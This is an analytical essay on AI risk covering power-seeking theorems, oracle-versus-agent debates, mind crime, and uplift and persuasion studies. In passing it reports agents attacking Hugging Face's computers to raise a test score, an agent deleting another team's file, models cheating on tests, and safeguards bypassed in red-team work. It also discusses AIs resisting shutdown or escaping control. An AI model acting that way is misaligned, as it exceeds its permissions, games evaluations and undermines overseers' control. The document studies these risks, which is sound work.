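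Whether a particular system would act this way depends on how much time it would take and how risky it would be. An AI that has to book a train ticket by noon would waste time by raising money first, and one that broke into a bank might get itself shut down. Money helps people with nearly every purpose, but most earn it rather than steal it, because stealing is risky and other people are strong enough to punish it. Convergence should therefore matter most for systems that have ambitious goals and plenty of time, and would lose little if caught. It gives no reason for concern about a system without goals.

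Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects that Omohundro made confident predictions about machines that nobody had built. In his view, such predictions assume an AI that works like a rigid logical calculator, with goals written as explicit statements and no ability to doubt a conclusion it has reached. No machine of that kind had come close to human-level general intelligence. Loosemore thinks human minds, of which there were about seven billion, settle on an answer by balancing many weak influences. They take account of context and can notice when a conclusion makes no sense.

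Today's language models are neural networks, which makes them closer to the kind of design Loosemore preferred. They usually understand what people mean, as he would have expected, but this has not kept them from treating other people's property as a means to an end. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face to improve a test score, and the agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file to get storage space. These cases are better evidence for convergence than any argument about ideal machines, although none of the agents was trying to gain lasting power.

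### The theorems and a toy case

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals. They proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is the best policy for most reward functions.

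In a toy case, an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose later among three outcomes. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Since three of them require the AI to stay on, staying on is the better choice three times in four.

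We can check this by counting. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes. Shutdown has the highest value in six of them, and one of the outcomes that require staying on has the highest value in the other 18. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the other three outcomes is worth 0.75, so the AI has more power, in Turner's sense, if it stays on.

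The result depends on the assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time, keeping the even spread between 0 and 1.

| Version of the toy case | Chance that staying on is better |
|---|---|
| Original case | 75% |
| Staying on keeps 99 outcomes open instead of three | 99% |
| The three outcomes always have the same value as one another | 50% |
| Chance picks among the three outcomes, and the AI has no say | 50% |
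| Developers add 0.5 to the value of shutdown | 27% |

Extra options help an AI only if it can choose among them and they differ in ways it cares about. The last row matters most for safety. Developers do not choose goals at random, and if they succeed in training an AI to value shutting down when asked, the usual preference for staying on can disappear. The theorems are more worrying if training fails in ways nobody can predict, because we would then know much less about the AI's goals and the assumption of random values would be closer to the truth.

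### What the critics accept

Turner and colleagues warned that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems describe agents that always make the best possible choice, and the agents developers train seldom do.

J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. The first bias arises because a gamble is worth an average of its possible results, which is seldom the highest value available. The second is on Bostrom's list, and the third resembles the toy case. But Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concluded that the three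 biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

Resources usually give an agent more choices, but acquiring some of them closes off options. An AI that spends a year building a data centre can't use that year for anything else, and random desires don't favour the data centre over the alternatives. To show that AI systems would be biased towards acquiring resources, we have to add facts about the world and about the kinds of goal they really have.

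Thorstad also argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. The theorems leave a large gap between keeping options open and taking power away from people. A student who chooses a broad degree keeps options open without anyone else losing anything. For a catastrophe to happen, an AI would have to gain enough from seizing control to try it despite the risk, and be able to succeed. The toy case includes no other people, so it can't show whether either condition would hold.

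In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that it may not help us much to predict what an AI will do. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, an AI might have to choose between a large bank account and a well-equipped laboratory, each of which lets it do things the other doesn't. We can predict more firmly that an agent will seek power if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it liked.

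Tarsney's exception matters because it makes convergence depend on capability. The usefulness of total control might decide what a system does if it could plausibly take control, but has little bearing on a weak system that has no way to get it. Evidence that today's agents rarely seek power is therefore reassuring about those agents, but it doesn't show that much stronger agents with the same goals would behave the same way.

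### Harm from access that people have already granted

Acquiring resources does affect how long harm lasts. If people notice that an AI is misbehaving and can turn it off, the damage usually stops. To stay out of their control, the AI would need copies elsewhere, a means of resisting, or owners who depended on it too much to turn it off. Loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, is therefore unlikely unless the AI acquires resources of some kind or people hand over so much that it has nothing left to acquire.

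A great deal of harm can happen before anyone notices. The Germanwings co-pilot did not need to gather resources, because the airline had already put him in charge of an aircraft. The AI in the waterworks example likewise used only the valves and the chlorine supply that the city had connected to it.

Suppose a manufacturer with 2,000 suppliers lets an AI agent pay invoices of up to £5,000 each without asking anyone. One morning a fraudster sends the agent a convincing notice that the suppliers' payments now go through a new bank, and the agent updates all their account details. If it then pays each supplier £5,000 that morning, it sends the fraudster £10 million without exceeding the limit on any payment.

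The agent hasn't designed a better agent, copied itself or obtained any new permissions. Its goal may be harmless, such as paying the suppliers on time.

The company could reduce the risk by limiting the total the agent can pay in a day and by having a person phone suppliers whose bank details change. An alarm that went off whenever the agent asked for more money or wider access would be useful against an AI that was trying to gain power, but it would not have gone off that morning, because every payment was within the limit the company had set.

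## An AI that only thinks or writes plans

The invoice agent did its damage through payments that the company had authorised it to make. An AI that can't pay anyone, send anything or open a valve looks much safer, and people have often proposed building only machines like that. But these machines vary widely in how much information they give people, from nothing to a complete set of instructions.

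### From silence to a full plan

The city in the waterworks example could take away its AI's control of the valves and still run it in several ways.

| Output | What the staff receive | What the staff still decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because nobody reads the results | Everything |
| Yes or no | "Yes", when they ask if a certain dose of chlorine would pass the tests | Which doses to ask about, and whether to use one |
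| Free text | An explanation of how dose, cost and test results are related | What to do about it |
| Full plan | A month's schedule of doses and valve settings | Whether to follow it |

The AI makes more of the choices in each row than in the one above. Staff who asked only yes-or-no questions would come across the afternoon trick only if someone thought to ask about cutting the chlorine after the laboratory had taken its samples. A month's schedule could include the trick as a few ordinary-looking lines among hundreds.

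Even yes-or-no answers could do harm, because each additional answer doubles the number of options they can select among. With n answers, there are 2^n options. Ten answers can select among 1,024 courses of action, twenty among more than a million, and thirty-three are enough to single out any one person on Earth.

The questioners keep some control because they decide what each answer means. If they ask only about the ten doses in the safety manual, the most the machine can do is steer them to the worst one. But they can get around their own limit by asking more questions. Five yes-or-no answers can pick out any letter of the alphabet, since 2^5 is 32, so staff who wanted a written plan of 2,000 letters could extract it with 10,000 questions. A narrow channel slows the machine's influence and makes it easier to inspect, but doesn't end it. A single wrong answer about whether a mushroom is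 safe to eat can kill someone.

### Suffering inside a sealed machine

In the chemistry example, the sealed run had no channel to the outside, and an engineer erased its results unread. Real seals are imperfect because a computer draws power and gives off heat and radio signals. If this one were perfect, the machine's thinking could hurt only someone inside it.

Bostrom takes this possibility seriously and calls it "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. If the simulated people have experiences, the AI has created and killed them without affecting anything outside the computer.

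Arbital's *Mindcrime*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. An AI that has to predict what people will do needs a model of them, and a more detailed model usually predicts better. At some level of detail, the model might itself be a person, though not necessarily a copy of anyone. Even everyday tasks can involve modelling a mind, such as working out what the writer of a toaster oven's instructions meant. An AI might also run and delete conscious models of its own possible future versions.

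The worry depends on three assumptions. The first is that computation can produce experience, which some people doubt. The second is that the AI would use models detailed enough to have experiences. Arbital concedes that an advanced AI would probably have more efficient methods than simulating one exact person after another. An insurer, for example, can predict how many of its customers will crash their cars without simulating any of them. But Arbital adds that an efficient model might still contain enough of whatever makes a person conscious. The third assumption is that the models can feel something bad, and some might be conscious without feeling pleasure or pain.

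If all the assumptions hold, the number of victims could be enormous, because nothing limits an AI to one model per person. An AI that tried out a thousand versions of everyone alive would run about eight trillion models. Arbital therefore describes mind crime as a possible disaster far larger than all human tragedy to date. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* observes, though, that it wouldn't stop actual people from getting on with their lives.

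One proposed safeguard is a test that labels a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know", so that an AI could run only programs in the first group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fears that developers could not ask an AI to devise the test, because it might simulate people reflecting on consciousness to find out what they would say after long reflection. Paul Christiano objected that an AI needs only a rough understanding of what people would find abhorrent to avoid the worst cases, and could ask about doubtful ones. He added that an AI able to overpower humanity but unable to reason about this would be catastrophic for other reasons. His answer seems right for an AI that people work with every day. But a sealed machine cannot ask about doubtful cases, so sealing it to protect people outside also removes one of the protections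 for anyone it simulates.

Nobody has shown that any existing program suffers, and people do not agree on what would count as evidence. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, a text on Bostrom's website, argues that this uncertainty is no excuse for complacency. It describes two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one hears what might be knocking. It could be the wind, but they clearly ought to check. The comparison supports checking machines too, but that is harder because the exterminators know what a trapped person sounds like, while we don't know what the equivalent of knocking would be in a machine, particularly one that has learned from human writing how people ask for help.

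### Theft, reuse and worried rivals

The model still exists after its results are erased. A thief could copy the file and run it on a computer with a network connection, or a new manager could decide that a sealed machine is a waste of money and unseal it. In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes worries about a rogue employee who removes an AI's restraints and gives it goals of the employee's choosing. He thinks this would be trivial with an AI built to act and somewhat harder with one built only to answer questions.

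The danger may come from the AI's owner. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) quotes Bostrom's warning that an oracle working exactly as intended would still be "a source of immense power" for its operator, who might have no right to that power and might use it badly. The owner of a sealed machine gains nothing from it until they open it, but they can open it at any time.

Other people may also react to the machine before anyone opens it. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) use game theory to show that a helpful and truthful AI can leave its user worse off just by being there. We can illustrate their abstract example with a mining company. Ore lies under one of two sites, with equal probability. The company can drill at either site or not at all. At the same time, a rival decides whether to fight for the company's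 customers or hold back. Each cell of the table lists the company's payoff first and the rival's second.

| Company's choice | Rival fights | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Drill at the right site | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Don't drill | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Drill at the wrong site | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an AI, the company has to guess where to drill. Its average payoff from guessing is −4 if the rival fights and −3 if the rival holds back, so it does better not to drill. The rival can work this out, so it holds back, and the company gets 3.

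Now the company acquires an AI that knows where the ore is and tells only the company. Whatever the rival does, the company gains more by drilling at the right site than by not drilling, so it will drill. The rival expects this and fights, and the company gets only 2. The company would have been better off without the AI, even though the advice was good and given in confidence.

The rival responds to advice it expects the company to receive. If it knew the machine would stay sealed, it would have no reason to change its behaviour. As Mattsson and colleagues point out, the company would do as well as before if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing informative. In practice, it would be hard to convince a rival that the owner will never look at the results. The example proves only that such losses are possible. In other situations, a rival might be more cautious about attacking a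 well-advised company. Rivals may also conclude that if one organisation could build such a machine, they can too.

Some hazards come from the machine's thinking, and others come from owning it. If the engineer switched the machine off and locked it in a safe, any suffering inside it would stop, so that is a hazard of thinking. A thief could still break into the safe, the owner could still take the machine out, and rivals could still fear that the owner would, so those are hazards of owning it. To reduce them, the owner needs good locks and a way for outsiders to check the seal, or has to destroy the model. Developers who worry about mind crime would instead have to change what the machine computes.

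The distinction blurs if the engineer saves the results instead of erasing them. The longer the machine thinks, the more a thief can steal.

### Whether hard goals require dangerous plans

An AI's thinking can guide what people do once they read the results. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger argues that "the danger is in the cognitive work" of finding a series of actions that leads to a very hard goal, rather than in something mysterious about agents or self-awareness.

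Bensinger's example of such a goal is building a fast computer simulation of a human brain. He asks readers to imagine picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve the goal, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. If we know only that the plan would succeed, he thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

He gives three reasons. First, to achieve something so difficult, whoever follows the plan would usually have to gain enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, the plan would be more likely to work if it included gathering resources and removing threats, which is instrumental convergence applied to plans instead of minds. Third, people depend on air, water and food that could instead be used to carry out the plan, and they might interfere with it, for example by building a rival AI.

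None of these reasons depends on the motives of the person or machine that carries out the plan. Kind people who followed it without understanding it would do as much damage as a malicious robot. But someone has to follow it, and in Bensinger's example the deaths come after someone presses a button. He counts thoughts and text as actions, which can obscure this. An unread plan is still a hazard, but the risk depends on who might use it.

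Selecting plans for success could favour dangerous ones even when most plans are harmless. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 plans use only resources the planner already owns, and the other 100 also seize other people's.

| | Easy goal | Hard goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a peaceful plan succeeds | 90% | 1% |
| Chance that a seizing plan succeeds | 90% | 50% |
| Successful peaceful plans | 810 | 9 |
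| Successful seizing plans | 90 | 50 |
| Share of successful plans that seize resources | 10% | 85% |

Knowing that a plan works is evidence that it isn't peaceful if it pursues the hard goal, but isn't evidence either way if it pursues the easy one.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and Bensinger's preference for shorter plans could weaken his argument, because instructions for seizing resources make a plan longer. If every extra binary digit halved a plan's weight, a plan that needed ten extra digits would start out 1,024 times less likely to be chosen. It would have to be more than 1,024 times as likely to succeed to become the more likely choice. This is plausible for a goal that peaceful plans almost never reach, but not for every goal that people find hard.

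### Real systems do not pick plans at random

Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward them for useful behaviour. Critics of Bensinger's argument expect a model trained this way to write plans much like the ones people write, and people rarely propose killing everyone as a step towards something else. If training makes some kinds of plan far more likely than others, we can't predict which kind a model will produce by counting all possible plans.

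Bensinger concedes that random selection is not a good description of machine learning. He replies that people are relaxed about plans because the plans they know were either weak or made by human brains, which share a psychology. AI models, he argues, lack that psychology and will not stay weak. He adds that a system can predict human writing without being like a human inside, just as a system can model clouds without being a cloud.

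This reply shows that imitation doesn't guarantee human motives, but it doesn't show that an imitator's plans would resemble random ones. The evidence from current agents is mixed. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face came from models trained on human writing, and they still used another company's computers to get a better test score. But the most reliable model in Gray Swan's test cheated in fewer than 1% of runs, so training can make such steps uncommon. Neither result involves a goal nearly as ambitious as simulating a brain, and Bensinger expects the trouble to come at that level of ambition.

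Some people who share Bensinger's fears think he is wrong to play down agents, because what they fear is a system that tries to achieve something. A planner can choose a plan for what it would accomplish if carried out, without wording it to persuade anyone to carry it out. Such a planner has no reason to prepare a more persuasive version in case the reader rejects the plan, whereas an agent with the same goal would have a reason to anticipate the refusal and get round it. The planner might still include a dangerous step, but it would not be trying to get that step past the reader.

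### Karnofsky's tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based a proposal for safer AI on this difference. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the proposal from his critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). His model was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose, and the driver can ask for another route or ignore them all.

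Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The tool then explains the calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, so he expected they could do the same with a very advanced AI. He thought such a tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

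*Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal of such an AI with a tool asked to prevent human suffering. The tool returns two plans: kill all humans, or cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might have carried out the first plan, but a person reading both would reject it at once. This protection is much weaker if the dangerous part of a plan is a technical detail on page 300.

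The spread of agents by late 2026 supports Karnofsky's claim that the two steps can be separated. The same language model can explain a command to a user or, with some extra software, run the command itself. But programmers who can replace "carry out" with "explain" can also reverse the change. Karnofsky thought we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, and chatbots fitted that picture well for a few years. Companies now sell agents that often finish programming tasks a skilled person would need a day or more to do, although most people still use AI through conversation.

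He had considered that people might build agents to gain power over their competitors. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore theories of safe AI, and that the right response was security to stop them. He was picturing a programmer who defied conventional wisdom out of greed. But agents came largely from well-known companies with their own safety researchers, who could make use of better theory.

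### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky later in 2012, arguing that a tool sounds safe mainly because we describe it in plain English, and that the difficulties appear when someone tries to specify the program. For most real problems, a planner cannot examine every possible plan, so the plan it displays depends on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

Explaining a plan can be as hard as finding it. A chess computer can show a player that they must move a pawn or lose the game, but the full justification is a search through billions of continuations. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence as a cancer treatment when no human could verify that it would work. Developers could reward explanations that users find convincing, but the program would then be selecting its words for their effect on the reader, which a tool was not supposed to do.

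Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of suggestions. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and a trading program places orders in a fraction of a second. The spread of AI agents has proved him right on this. It is weaker evidence about whether people could check a superhuman plan, because that depends on the subject. A computer can check every step of a formal proof even if no person can follow the whole argument, but nobody has a program that can do the same for a plan to reorganise a hospital.

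Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. That still looks right because developers now build both from the same models. A fault that training puts into a model can show up in its advice as well as its actions.

### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern argued in 2016 that tool AIs would lose to agents even if the tools were safer, partly for economic reasons. People want to get to the airport more than they want directions to it. Human approval also limits how fast a system can work. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double its speed. As the program improves, its owner has more to gain from removing the person.

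The other part is that agents should be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own examples learns more from each one. If a program learning to tell cats from dogs has seen 99 dogs and one cat, it should ask for more cats. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself and learning from the results. Gwern adds a simple proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool, since it can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, unlike the agent that deleted another team's file.

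Of the four writers, Gwern made the prediction that has held up best. Customers wanted finished work, and companies built agents to supply it. Gwern acknowledged that regulation and fear of disasters might slow this down, but expected the pressure to build agents to continue, and so far it has.

The argument about intelligence is less decisive against tools than it seems, because it uses "action" very broadly. Gwern counts a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine and how long to keep computing, neither of which affects anything outside the computer. AlphaGo acted on a simulated board, and its developers could have used the finished program only to suggest moves. An AI may therefore need to act in order to learn, but not need access to things like bank accounts once it is trained. The economic argument, rather than the one about intelligence, explains why people give it that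 access.

### Byrnes and the line at the screen

Gwern's argument suggests that research on safe oracles is pointless because someone will always build agents. Byrnes disagreed in 2019. He argued that however powerful a safe AI is, somebody will probably be tempted to try a more powerful and less safe design. People will therefore have to agree to stop somewhere, and they could stop at oracles. An oracle could still speed up science and advise people on how to build a better oracle or a safe agent.

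He also thought an agreement would be easier to enforce at that point. The most advanced AIs would be allowed only to "output pixels onto a screen", and outside inspectors would have some chance of verifying this. A rule that permitted agents with a small impact on the world would lead to endless arguments about what counts as small. Byrnes assumed that developers already knew how to make an oracle honest, and he did not claim that the rule would remove every danger. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

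By late 2026 the leading developers had gone past the point where Byrnes proposed to stop. This confirms his view that the agreement would be hard to reach, but it doesn't refute his claim that other agreements would be harder still, because no government has tried to impose his rule. The evidence counts more strongly against his hope for a technical barrier, which he had warned might be low or absent depending on how developers built the oracle. With language models the barrier is low, because a fairly simple program can pass a model's text to other software as commands.

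Byrnes's rule also lacks a clear boundary. He wanted to exempt narrow systems such as factory robots but admitted that he didn't know exactly where to draw the line, so a company could claim that its agent was narrow. And an AI that obeyed the rule perfectly could still display a complete plan, which a user could copy and give to a less capable agent to carry out.

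## Harm through the people who read an AI's answers

A user can also carry out an AI's plan, and an answer can do harm without containing a plan. A reader may learn how to do something dangerous or come to believe something false. The AI may also agree with someone who is ill or desperate when they need to be challenged. Researchers have measured the first two effects in large experiments, but much of the evidence about people in crisis comes from individual cases and lawsuits.

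### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI's help than with other available sources. An AI that only repeats a public textbook gives a would-be poisoner almost no uplift, because he could have read the textbook. To measure uplift, researchers usually give two randomly chosen groups the same task and let only one of them use AI. Ideally, whoever scores the results doesn't know which group produced them.

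The result depends on what the comparison group can use. Most trials give it the ordinary internet. The AI company Reflection instead compared its new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, to find out what Beam would add to the AI already available. Participants in this small trial wrote plans with help from one model or the other, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the study is not statistically significant. This comparison suits a company deciding whether to release one more model, but it can hide a gradual rise in danger. If ten developers in turn release models that are each slightly more helpful than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small difference.

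The task a trial sets also matters. Many trials ask only for a written plan, but a person who can describe a procedure may not be able to perform it. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, use "real uplift" for cases where an AI raises an untrained person's practical skill enough to complete a complex task competently. They explain that biology gets so much of this attention because lack of skill is one of the main barriers left to misuse. Governments can control nuclear weapons partly by controlling the materials, but biological agents occur in nature and reproduce.

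Finally, the same result can look larger or smaller depending on how researchers express it. Suppose 20 people in 100 succeed without AI and 30 in 100 succeed with it. The gain is ten percentage points, the success rate is 1.5 times as high, and the odds of success are 1.7 times as high. All three figures are correct, but readers often mistake the last one, the odds ratio, for a ratio of success rates and so overestimate the effect.

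### Trials on paper and on screen

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published studies of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It lists two early trials, both from 2024, that found no significant effect, one of which involved 30 experts. A later trial found uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4.

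The largest effects come from written and computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult problems relevant to biological security to 57 people with little or no experience of biology. ("LLM" stands for large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Some participants could use several leading models from 2025, and the rest had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with the models, a little more than a threefold increase. The paper's summary describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

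AI users also beat experts on three of the four tests experts had taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Most of the written answers came from ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 typically did one programming task each. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that AI helped these participants than it does about how much AI would help people in general.

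One exception was a long virology problem, on which the AI group did no better than the others. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that contained the key method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the AI group's advantage, since nobody had to find the method. This test is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

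Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar effect in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure than people who used only the internet. The practical difference this makes depends on how many would have succeeded without AI. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, about 34% of the AI group did. If only 1% of the internet group succeeded, about 4.5% of the AI group did.

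### Trials in the laboratory

Far fewer studies have had people do the physical work. In a pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried a common, harmless procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded either way, chance would still have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time.

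The pilot also revealed problems that a written test would miss. While designing the pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with speech and video, and it frequently told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The model they finally used mostly avoided this, but some of its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind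 and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Study and task | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, problems on a computer | about 5% | just over 17% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, whole procedure at first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
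| Hong and colleagues, easiest core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI therefore made no clear difference to the main result in the largest trial. The AI group did better on the easiest core task, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

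These results reassured many people who had expected worse. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. But because so few people in either group succeeded, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

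A written test doesn't measure manual skill. Participants in both groups of the largest trial said YouTube helped them more than any single AI model did, probably because techniques such as keeping cells free from contamination are easier to copy from a video than from text.

Tests also tend to contain precise questions written by experts, and a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. In the computer-based study, novices who used AI often did worse than AI alone. On one molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, while novices who could consult it scored 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined one.

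Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that some of the beginners' failures that had looked like clumsiness began with a model's mistake. The 2026 models they tested no longer made several of these mistakes, so the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date.

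The results may also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 10% of people can write a workable plan with the internet and 60% can with AI, but only 5% of either group has the manual skill to carry it out. AI then raises the success rate from 0.5% to 3%, a sixfold increase. In groups of 77, that would mean about two successes with AI and none or one without. Researchers could not tell that difference from luck in a trial of this size, even though a sixfold increase would matter a great deal if millions of people could use the model.

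One of the laboratory trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. People may get better at using AI, and other companies may build tools that make it easier to use. The trial also included only beginners. A team of trained biologists would understand the answers and could spot errors, so it might gain more from the same model, but a trial with experts would be much harder to run. AI companies also released four new leading models while the trial was in progress.

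Even a large uplift doesn't lead directly to harm, because few people want to cause an outbreak and those who do face other obstacles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

### Knowledge without an aim

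An AI with no aims of its own can still give dangerous knowledge to a reader who intends to do harm. Making the AI more honest or less goal-directed doesn't solve this problem. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe an AI designed to have no stake in what its predictions bring about. Their safety guarantee excludes deliberate misuse of an honest system and harm from its honest mistakes.

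Books and search engines also give dangerous people information. Trials that compare AI with the internet already account for this, because the control group has both. AI adds the ability to fit an explanation to the reader's situation and answer the next question when something goes wrong. A human expert can do this too, but a criminal would first have to find one willing to help, and would risk being reported to the police while looking.

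Unlike a book, an AI can refuse to answer, but AISI has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tested. The effort required varies greatly. For biological misuse, its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people who used AI gave no sign that the safeguards had caused them difficulty. Some participants may never have asked for anything the models were supposed to refuse, so this figure does not show that the safeguards would have failed against a real attacker.

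### Experiments on political persuasion

An AI can also influence people who never asked it for help with anything dangerous. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in Britain and had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a set of statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

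Typical effects were around ten points. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points on average, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Among some participants contacted a month after talking to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made AI persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
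| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it had written | 3.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, in models with public weights | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
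| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Giving the AI information about the person made it only slightly more persuasive, although many people fear that AI will persuade by studying each person's weaknesses. Instructing it to provide information worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. When instructed to provide information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in an average conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise.

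The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using both AI and professional fact-checkers. The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. This is likely because a model made to produce more and more supporting facts runs out of true ones, while a listener who can't check 25 claims in nine minutes is impressed by the number.

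A study in *Nature* the same month found smaller effects on people's views of presidential candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Opinions about famous candidates are probably more settled, and so harder to change, than opinions about issues such as public sector pay.

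In these experiments, researchers paid people to take part and measured what they said. Outside an experiment, a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its AI, and someone whose answer moves from 40 to 50 on a scale may still vote the same way. The results are best read as evidence of what AI can do once it has a person's attention.

### Conspiracy theories

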